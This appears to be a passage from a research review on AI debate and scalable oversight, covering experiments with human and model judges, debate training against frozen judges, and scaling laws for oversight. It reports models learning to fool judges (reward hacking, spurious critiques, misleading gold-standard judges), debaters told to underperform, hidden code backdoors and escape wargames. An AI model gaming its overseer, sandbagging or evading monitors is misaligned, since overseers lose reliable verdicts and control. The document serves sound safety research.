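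The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This is a mistake even for someone who has good reason to trust the model. Suppose research contradicts 40% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident in each answer should rise to about 83% when she finds no contradiction and drop to zero when she finds one, so her average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to 50%. In general, a person who weighs evidence correctly will on average lose confidence in false claims as she learns more. The participants' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. These results rest on only 12 wrong answers, which may have been unusually hard to refute.

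Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Several wrote that they had decided GPT-4 was right because they found nothing to contradict it. Ought's judges made a similar mistake when they did not notice that a piece of evidence was missing. An overseer with this habit will accept a false claim whenever the evidence against it is hard to find, and asking her to do more research may make the problem worse.

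Recchia and colleagues draw two lessons for other experiments, the first about what to compare an oversight method with. A judge who always trusts the AI scores 50% in ordinary consultancy, where the AI argues for a wrong answer half the time, but scores as well as the AI does in *open consultancy*, where it argues for the answer it believes. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges overseeing a leading model had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy. The second lesson is that guessing what a model would answer may be enough to bias an overseer towards that answer. For instance, someone deciding whether a system is safe may start from its good record on everything else.

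The researchers used simple methods and did not test a debate of several rounds. A debater arguing the other side might provide the contradiction that these participants could not find themselves.

### The same debates in front of people and models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts with a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. In a pair about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement is that the government banned such flights, holding back an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that the idea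 was not viable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. Each human judge saw one debate or consultancy, picked a statement before and after it, and rated their confidence. The researchers also asked beforehand about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, to separate judges with a true general belief from those with a false one. Across five experiments, 507 people took part.

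Among the 92 people who judged a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 people) to 57.6% (53 people). Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 changed their minds, compared with 4 of the 38 who were right. Guessing again would have brought some improvement, because the group started below 50%, but it does not explain that difference. Accuracy among the 80 people in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

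The result is encouraging but modest, since more than four in ten judges still chose the wrong one of two answers after the debate. The final accuracies in debate and consultancy differed by nine percentage points, which could be chance in groups of this size, so the case for debate rests on the change in accuracy within the debate group. When other judges saw a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic, 58.4% were right, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing.

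Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to eight AI models. Without further instructions, the five larger ones were between 85% and 93% correct before the debates, probably because they had learned the facts in training. Debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the other three changed little. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

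The researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief so that they would start out wrong. The table shows the share of correct answers before and after each format, both for people and for Claude Sonnet 4 under such instructions.

| Judge | General belief | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | True | 62% → 70% | 60% → 58% |
| People | False | 20% → 44% | 38% → 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
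| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

Debate moved people towards the truth whatever they had believed, but it moved Claude towards its assigned belief, although Claude's changes in this version of the experiment were small enough to be due to chance. The pattern was stronger when the final question concerned a different aspect of the topic. Consultancy moved Claude towards whatever the consultant argued.

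The paper's title is broader than these results. Under the same kind of instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%. The instructions also told each model to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted these demands as contradictory, so a model that stuck to its false belief may have been following the instruction to play a part.

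### A model as a stand-in for people

Developers cannot ask a person to judge every debate in a training run, so the safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses a model that simulates people. The model has to react to arguments as people do, mistakes included, so similar accuracy is not enough. After consultancy, Claude was right 48.0% of the time and people 48.8%, but consultancy had affected them differently. People had become much more confident, while their accuracy had hardly changed. Claude had become less confident, less accurate where it started with a true belief, and more accurate where it started with a false one.

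If correcting a false belief works on people but not on the stand-in, debaters trained with the stand-in as judge would have little reason to learn to do it. They would also be rewarded for arguments that persuade the stand-in but would persuade no person. The stand-in here was Claude Sonnet 4 with a short instruction, which is a crude imitation of a person. A model trained on many human verdicts might come much closer, but Carro and colleagues did not test one.

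Whether people or models judge better also depends on what the judge already knows. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had both judge debates about stories that only the debaters could read. People were more accurate than the models in every format. The models could not draw on remembered facts, as they probably did on Carro and colleagues' questions, and they too gained from debate. A developer who compares a model standing in for human judges with people on familiar facts therefore learns little about how the model will judge unfamiliar material.

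Carro and colleagues also sorted their human judges into groups of three after the fact and took each group's majority vote, giving more weight to confident judges. These votes went from 45.8% correct before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the study. Discussing the debate with each other made people more confident, but their accuracy stayed at about 62%. These findings are relevant to three of UK AISI's questions, though the researchers regard their results on groups as preliminary.

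Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 acting as judges did no better than three. When three copies had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels that did not have to agree, a lone copy with the right answer gave in more often than a lone copy with the wrong one (26% against 18%). Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, where it rose from 58% to 64%. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar limit for small models that mark answers as right or wrong. The best panel of three scored 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the leading models shared most of their mistakes.

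### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let their debaters say what they believed, whereas Carro and colleagues always made one debater defend a falsehood. A *proposer* solved a problem and defended its solution, a *critic* read the solution and agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. They used 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, for which they could check every solution automatically. The judge saw the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden facts to reveal.

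The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded how often it had worked something out for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
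|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the top three pairings, though a simpler prompt cut the gain in the first from 14.0 points to 7.3. The effects in the remaining two pairings could be chance. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic's first message accounted for the whole improvement, and leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts.

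Elasky and colleagues propose two requirements for a gain. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge, for example, did its own checking in 82% of the reviewed consultancy verdicts but only 31% of the reviewed debate verdicts.

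Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether each one matters. Separating them would require a strong critic paired with a judge that does not check, or a weak critic paired with one that does. The experiment also had only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues describe the conditions as a hypothesis.

Checking may not have been necessary for the gains in this experiment. A judge who simply repeated the opinion of a more accurate critic would also improve, and judges in the three successful pairings finished within three points of their critic's score. They also checked the critic's claims, but when a critic gives its honest opinion, checking and copying can produce much the same score. The scores would differ if the critic had learned to mislead, because only a judge who checked its claims could catch it. Elasky and colleagues did not include such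 a critic.

The critic's advantage over the judge depends on both models, so an analysis of the overseer alone would miss it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself but gained a great deal from a critic. The gpt-oss judge solved 59% of its programming tasks and gained almost nothing. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but Elasky and colleagues also found that a judge's own ability did not predict which pairings would benefit. They recommend measuring the critic's advantage before relying on debate. Developers would need problems with known answers to measure this, and the advantage may differ on problems without known answers.

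### Whose mistake was it?

When a judge reaches the wrong verdict, either she misjudged a good case or the honest debater argued poorly. The difference matters for the choice of analysis because the honest debater's mistakes should become rarer as AI systems improve, while the judge's mistakes will remain unless someone trains her, helps her or allows for her errors.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to separate the two. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, debated and judged hard questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story and could quote short passages. The judge, who had not read it, decided when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

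Michael and colleagues then looked at why judges reached wrong verdicts. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or straight after changing her mind, so nobody could respond to her final reasoning. In consultancy, 52% of the mistakes happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. The researchers concluded that better debaters should make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable.

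These percentages are weaker evidence about the effect of better debaters than they seem. Suppose an honest debater finds the decisive passage in 80% of debates, and the judge sees its importance in 80% of those. If she is wrong in all other cases, she errs in 36 debates out of 100. The passage never came up in 20 of these 36, so someone reading the transcripts will blame the debater for 56% of the errors. But a perfect debater would prevent only 16 of those 20 errors, because the judge would have overlooked the passage in the other four. The reader also knows the right answer, which makes a missed argument look more decisive than it might have seemed to the judge. And one debate can contain both faults, if the judge stops just before the debater would have produced the evidence.

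A better test is to replace either the assistants or the overseer and keep the other the same. When Michael and colleagues kept human judges but switched the debaters to GPT-4, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, so the debaters' skill mattered. Carro and colleagues kept the debaters and changed the judge. The same kind of debate that corrected people's false beliefs did not correct Claude's, so the judge mattered too. These results can't be used to divide the blame into percentages, because the value of a better debater depends on whether the judge can use what the debater finds.

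Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debates between AI models in 2024, with weaker models as judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly when the judge could see all the information. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Kenton and colleagues suggested that models trained to answer questions may be unused to judging debates, which would place the cause with the judge. The gpt-oss judge fits that suggestion, because it checked solutions well until a critic was added. But the critic had no advantage over the judge, so either of them could have caused the poor result.

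### Debaters who have not practised on the judge

None of these experiments shows what debaters would do after long training against the judge. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues saw GPT-4's honest answers, and the mistakes in them had not been selected for being hard to notice. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for statements the researchers had written in advance, without knowing what the judge believed. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe how judges cope with typical debates, not with the worst claims a debater could find. Elasky and colleagues used trained models but gave them no reward for winning.

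Michael and colleagues came closer to real competition. Their debaters practised over several months, competed on a leaderboard and learned after each debate how the judge had decided. The judges received the same feedback, so both sides could improve. The debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiments used best-of-16 sampling, in which a model drafts sixteen versions of an argument and submits the one that scores best.

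Sixteen drafts are too few to be likely to reveal a rare flaw in the judge. If one argument in a thousand exploits such a flaw, and the drafts are independent, the chance that any of the sixteen does so is 1.6%. The chance of the flaw appearing at least once in 92 judgments of ordinary debates is about 9%. Debaters trained by reinforcement learning make many more attempts, so they are more likely to find it.

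## Training debaters against a judge that never changes

Reinforcement learning gives debaters long practice in front of one judge, which they lacked in the experiments described so far. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report on such training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Their judge was *frozen*, meaning it did not change while the debaters learned, so it could not adapt to anything they discovered about it.

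### The generator, the critic and the judge

A *generator* writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, ending in a final answer. A *critic* reads the solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both the generator and the critic. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both debaters can reason at length in private, but the judge sees only what they write for it. The judge votes eight times on each debate. If six votes go to the generator, the generator's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

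For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a generator with no critic, so the judge had to rely on the solution alone. They also trained one with *verified rewards*, which come from a program that compares each final answer with the known one. They used this condition to estimate the best result they could hope for. In the other two conditions, they used the known answers only for measurement. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems, which the debaters did not train on. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training.

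The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses four counts: correct solutions accepted (TP), wrong solutions rejected (TN), wrong solutions accepted (FP) and correct solutions rejected (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The MCC is 1 if every verdict is correct, and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to which solutions are right. Here is an invented example with 100 solutions, of which 70 are right:

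| Situation | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Generator's average reward | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.70 | 80% | 0.52 |
| The generator has learned to fool the judge | 68 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.93 | 73% | 0.25 |
| The critic has learned to fool the judge | 20 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.22 | 48% | 0.24 |

Kenton and colleagues treat a falling Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as the sign of reward hacking. When the generator fools the judge, the MCC falls by half, but the share of correct verdicts drops by only seven percentage points, because the judge accepts nearly all solutions and most of them are right. The MCC also falls when the critic fools the judge, although the generator's reward then moves in the opposite direction from the first case.

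### A lone generator wears the judge down

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone, frozen judge | 72.6% | Falls |
| Debate, frozen judge | 74.7% | Holds |
| Verified rewards | 77.3% | Levels off |

The lone generator improved at first, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to add material that swayed the judge without improving the mathematics. One such behaviour appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete.

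The judge's behaviour changed during training even though its weights were frozen. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. How carefully it checked a solution evidently depended on how the solution was written, and training changed how solutions were written. A developer who measured the judge's error rate at the start and assumed it would stay the same because the judge was frozen would have been badly misled.

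With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the generator's accuracy did not collapse. Its peak accuracy was only about two percentage points higher, which closes 45% of the gap between the lone generator and verified rewards. The 45% figure is uncertain because the researchers ran verified rewards only once. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but concede that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

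Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the higher peak in accuracy. A developer without known answers to check against can't tell when accuracy peaks, so can't stop training there.

However, they trained the debaters with a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch of examples trained the generator to write solutions. The debating generator had therefore had less training than the lone one at any given step, which might explain some of its stability. Training a lone generator equally slowly would help check this. Some evidence suggests that the debate had settled down and was not just changing slowly. When the researchers matched debaters from different points in training against each other, they found that neither side was improving consistently after about 40% of the run.

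Two attempts to make the judge's task easier did worse than the lone generator. In one, the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem, in the hope that a right solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. The generator learned to exploit this judge even faster. In the other, the generator had to write its solution as short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format made the mathematics harder to do.

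The researchers also noticed that learning to score well with the judge carried over to new problems unusually well. With verified rewards, the generator did much better on the problems it had trained on than on held-out ones, but this gap was much smaller with the judge's rewards. They tentatively suggest that the judge has the same weaknesses whatever the problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. In the first section's table, an assistant made N attempts at a single question. But if a flaw in the judge can be exploited on every question, attempts at any of them can help the assistant find it, and the assistant can then use it on all of them.

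### The critic needs a word limit

The critic gets more reward when the judge rejects a solution, whether or not the solution is correct. If the generator solves three quarters of the problems correctly, an honest critic gives up most of its reward on those problems. The critic often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did by the end. It had learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, which convinced the judge, but also to object to trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problem.

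The judge favoured long arguments, so in preliminary runs the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the generator's accuracy collapsed during these runs. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for any excess. Training was stable at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will normally lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

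The word limit on the critic compensates for a flaw in the judge, which gives long arguments more weight than they deserve. The limit also gives the judge less information, whereas Barnes and Christiano's rule for clarifying ambiguous statements gave it more. If a critic needs 300 words to explain a subtle error but is allowed fewer, the judge may accept the wrong solution, and the generator earns a reward for it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may exclude substantive critiques of this kind.

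For an assistant-centred analysis, the 150-word limit reduces the set of strategies that the judge has to withstand. This is legitimate, since every debate has rules. But the researchers chose the limit after seeing one weakness exploited, so it is evidence about that weakness and not about others that can be exploited within 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found that the critic still relied heavily on emphatic language under the limit. One way to test how much the limit compensates for the judge would be to keep the same debaters, use a stronger judge and raise the limit gradually. If accuracy held up, the limit had been substituting for a better judge. Kenton and colleagues name stronger judges as one possible way to allow longer critiques, but they did not run this test.

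The researchers ran an experiment that points to the judge as the bottleneck. They froze the generator and trained only the critic, using the known answers. When they rewarded the critic for correctly judging whether a solution was right, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too hard to change, or too noisy to learn from.

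Part of the difficulty may be that the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, whereas in debate theory it rules on one small step. A flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so a judge that spots an error may have to solve the whole problem itself, which this judge could do only two thirds of the time.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve a problem without help. With no critic, the generator learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the generator's accuracy, and adding a third turn, in which the generator answered the critique, slowed it more. With all three turns, training against the weakened judge produced a generator nearly as accurate as training against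 the ordinary judge with a critic alone. The third turn made no difference with the ordinary judge, presumably because the critic had already kept that judge's verdicts stable.

An extra round can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge. The transcripts are less reassuring than the accuracy. Without the third turn, the critic mostly bluffed, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. With it, the critic behaved much as before and the generator answered in the same style, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues call this tentatively encouraging but say neither debater learned to argue as they had hoped.

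In both comparable cases, the MCC fell at about the same rate, though it was lower throughout for the weakened judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is initially. An overseer-centred analysis that tests the judge only once, before training, does not measure that deterioration.

### Rewards override instructions

In most runs, the critic's prompt told it to be an honest broker, to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. In one run, the prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. The critic ended up behaving the same way under both prompts. Honest agreement earned less reward than a successful attack, so training removed the agreement.

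The researchers also tried telling the generator to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Its accuracy was very low at first, but it learned to ignore the instruction and eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as a generator with the normal prompt. They suggest that solving a problem correctly is an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

Rewards therefore led an honest critic to mislead and made a misleading generator mostly accurate. This supports Wei Dai's argument that the training process can attack an overseer even when no agent intends to. Although training can override instructions, it doesn't reliably correct bad ones. When the researchers told the critic to mislead the *weakened* judge, training did not remove the behaviour, because the judge kept falling for it. The generator's accuracy still rose about as much as with an ordinary critic.

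Kenton and colleagues point out that these prompts are a mild test, because a harmful aim that a system acquired through its own training might be more persistent. Even prompted behaviour can be slow to disappear. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that debaters told to underperform on one topic recovered more slowly on that topic than on others.

### When accuracy rises and the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues had run a similar experiment in 2026, also with competition mathematics and a weaker, fixed judge. Their generator became more accurate, as Kenton and colleagues' did, but their critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and the judge's verdicts got worse as training went on.

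A generator can learn mathematics from a judge whose verdicts are getting worse, as long as the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution still receives six times as much reward on average, so training continues to favour right solutions. If the critic improves until the judge rejects everything, the generator can no longer learn from the judge's verdicts. This would explain why accuracy rose in one experiment with a critic that exploited the judge and collapsed in Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit.

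Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to how well each model could handle its problems before training. The model that Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of their problems and judge solutions to them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team restricted the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. At Google DeepMind, the problems were harder and the model more capable, so both debaters still had skills to learn. This explanation is plausible, because a critic that has no more mathematics to learn can improve only at persuasion. But Google DeepMind's critic also exploited the judge until the researchers limited its word count, so the word limit may explain as much as the choice of problems, and nobody has varied the two separately.

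### Selection as a cheap substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, and each one mixes the effects of the debate rules with those of many technical settings. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on debate, tried to get around this with *best-of-n* selection. For each question, the researchers collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, for longer debates, 20 replies to each critique. They had a weaker judge score the resulting transcripts. They then worked out which solution would be chosen if the generator drew n solutions from the pool, with replacement, and kept the one that scored best. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom of a pool of N, its chance of being chosen is

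(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

The first term is the probability that no draw beats the solution, and the second is the probability that every draw falls below it. In a pool of 50, the judge's favourite is drawn at least once 2% of the time when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. The researchers could strengthen the critic similarly by having it draw m critiques and keep the most damaging one. A larger n or m stands for more training, and the researchers could change one while holding the other fixed.

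Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the debater on 28 questions drawn from sets of programming problems, formal proofs and visual puzzles. Selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming problems when there was no critic, but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. Adding a critic generally helped, and it stopped the decline on the programming problems. Adding a reply helped on the programming problems and puzzles but made results worse on the proofs. Letting the critic choose from ten critiques, instead of giving it one at random, made no measurable difference overall.

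A follow-up comment on the report suggests that extra critiques help mainly by smoothing out differences between one critique and the next. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the most damaging one added little in most cases.

The effect of a stronger critic also varied by question. On some programming problems, the more damaging critiques found an input on which the program failed. On one problem, no critique found such an input, and selecting the more damaging critiques made the result worse. Selecting for damage therefore helped when the critic could find the decisive fact, but otherwise favoured critiques that persuaded the judge for other reasons.

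This seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's results. In preliminary experiments there, critics not trained alongside the generator did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the two together is essential. A difference in the amount of search could explain the disagreement. A fixed critic and a fixed judge form one fixed source of reward. Picking from ten or twenty solutions is too little search to expose many of its weaknesses, but long training of the generator may expose them, and then only a critic that keeps learning can respond. Arcadia Alignment itself says that the benefit of a stronger critic might appear only under more pressure on the generator.

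The method also treats every question separately, so it cannot reveal a way of fooling the judge that a model learns on one question and uses on the rest. In Google DeepMind's training, that kind of trick carried over well between questions. A failure under selection is therefore a useful warning, but a success is weak evidence of what a long training run would find. The experiment is also hard to generalise from because the debaters had no private reasoning. Critics sometimes raised several false objections before reaching a real one, by which point the judge may have stopped believing them. Selection is cheaper than training, but the debaters alone still cost about $500 a question.

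### What a frozen judge makes visible, and what it hides

If the judge is frozen during training, any decline in its verdicts must come from what the debaters write. Researchers can also pair the same judge with a lone generator, a generator with a critic, and a longer debate, and see where its verdicts worsen most slowly. This set-up centres on the assistants, although it measures the overseer's error. But a training run follows only one path through the possible strategies, so the judge could have a large flaw that the run didn't find, even if its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) stays stable.

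In a real project, developers who saw a judge favouring long critiques would probably train it on examples of its mistakes or replace it with a newer model. The frozen judge also has no memory of earlier debates, so it can't learn to discount an empty tactic, as a person might after seeing it many times. For both reasons, the experiments may exaggerate how quickly debaters would defeat a judge that people maintain. But developers can only correct errors they notice. Even without known answers, they would notice a critic that wins every debate, but they might miss one that wins 40% when it deserves to win 25%. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working better than an updated judge as models become more capable, because the critic's abilities grow with the generator's, but their experiments did not compare the two.

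The results also provide little evidence about human judges. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training, while the gap between a person and a far more capable AI system may lead to different kinds of failure. People may care less about length and more about something that a language model ignores. This matters less in the future training that Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe, where the current generation of models would judge the next generation's debates, and people would write the rules, audit the results and revise the protocol. Only the generator's first answer would reach users, so a misleading critic would be acceptable as long as the generator learned to give correct answers. The human overseer would then have to notice that a model judge was failing, which people did not have to do in any of these experiments.

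That would be hardest on tasks without known answers, such as open-ended research, where developers most want a judge. The MCC cannot be calculated for these tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training with a smaller judge and using the verdicts of a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how training against a fixed judge could go wrong. They trained smaller judges to agree with a large "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b. They then froze the smaller judges and trained other models, without a critic, to get high scores from them. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a score, and others did not. Both kinds agreed with the gold standard about equally well in an ordinary test, but they led to very different results in training. Under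 the judges that did not reason, the reward rose while the gold-standard score fell, which is a familiar sign of reward hacking.

Under the judges that reasoned, both scores rose because the models had learned to write responses that misled the gold standard as well as the judges used in training. The responses also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, one small model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, beat the reference model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The gold standard could perhaps be expected to share the smaller judges' weaknesses, because they had learned from its reasoning, but GPT-4.1 had no such connection to them. The problem was not visible in any of the scores, and Liu and colleagues discovered it by reading the responses.

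## Letting the strength of both sides vary

Google DeepMind's researchers trained debaters against a frozen judge, but over time developers will replace both, because each generation of models brings stronger assistants and overseers. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and an assistant trying to get past it, and estimate how the result depends on the ability of each.

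### Ratings for overseeing and for evading

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the results of many games into one number per player. If the overseer's rating is E_O and the assistant's is E_A, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400)).

Equally rated sides each win half the time. If the assistant is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the overseer wins 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, of games. If the assistant is 200 points ahead, the overseer wins about 24% of games.

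Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in every game, one for overseeing and one for evading oversight. They compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once better play is impossible. On the rising part,

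E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where g is the model's general rating, g₁ is the rating at which its skill starts to rise from the minimum E₁, and α is the number of points it gains in the game for each point of general ability. All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple counting game. The weakest models often failed to make legal moves, and the strongest all played the winning strategy.

The researchers then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw that the assistant has hidden in a program. Wargames are role-played scenarios in which an AI system tries to escape control. The fourth game is debate, in which the judge is the overseer.

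General ability helped the villagers more than it helped the player hiding among them. It also helped the judges in debate but hardly changed the debaters' ratings. Stronger models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

### A chain of overseers

When an assistant is too strong for the available overseer, developers could proceed in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. With n equal steps and a slope α of 1 for both skills, Engels and colleagues put the probability of success at

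p = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n).

G is the difference in general rating between the final assistant and the first overseer, and D is the difference between their ratings in the game. With one step, this is the ordinary Elo formula. The table shows two invented games with G = 400. If an overseer and an assistant have equal general ability, they are evenly matched in one game (D = 400), and the overseer is 300 points ahead in the other (D = 100).

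| Steps | Evenly matched game | Game that favours the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% |
| 3 | 3% | 38% |

Extra steps help only if the game favours the overseer, and even then each one adds another chance to fail.

Engels and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate how often the best chain would succeed at a general gap of 400 points. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, about 10% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These figures are not directly comparable, because a debate judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while villagers who guess at random in Mafia almost never win. At this gap, the judge in a debate therefore contributes almost nothing.

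These figures are for a single contest, and Engels and colleagues point out that the risk grows with repetition. If oversight failed only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure would pass 50% after 69 contests.

These estimates go beyond the data. The general ratings of the 14 models ran from 1103 to 1377, so no overseer in the experiments faced an assistant more than 274 points stronger. The estimate for 400 points assumes that the fitted lines continue and that neither skill levels off. The researchers also prompted models to deceive and did not train the debaters against the judge, so the debaters' flat ratings are weak evidence about the trained critics at Google DeepMind that learned to exploit a judge.

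A rating also reduces an overseer to one number. Suppose one judge misses each false claim with probability 1/11. Another misses every false claim about entry rules but no others, and such claims come up in 1/11 of debates. Both judges win ten debates out of eleven, so they get the same rating, 400 points above their opponents. But a debater who learns to steer every debate towards entry rules will always beat the second judge, without any gain in general ability. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a blind spot in nine AI safety monitors. The size of the blind spot had no detectable link to the monitors' capability, though a sample of nine could reveal only a strong link.

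### An auditor with a reason to look

Engels and colleagues assume that an overseer uses the ability it has. But an AI overseer trained with rewards may learn that checking isn't worth the effort. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this problem with a model from the economics of law enforcement, in which offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the risk of getting caught and the penalty.

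A *solver* answers a question, and an *auditor* decides whether to have the answer checked. The solver gains a small amount, Ω, from a bad answer, because ordinary training can favour answers that merely sound right. If an audit exposes the bad answer, the solver loses P. The auditor earns c for catching a bad answer, pays a for every audit, and pays a further f if the answer turns out to be good. The two sides are in balance when

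share of good answers = (c − a) / (c + f), and
share of answers audited = Ω / P.

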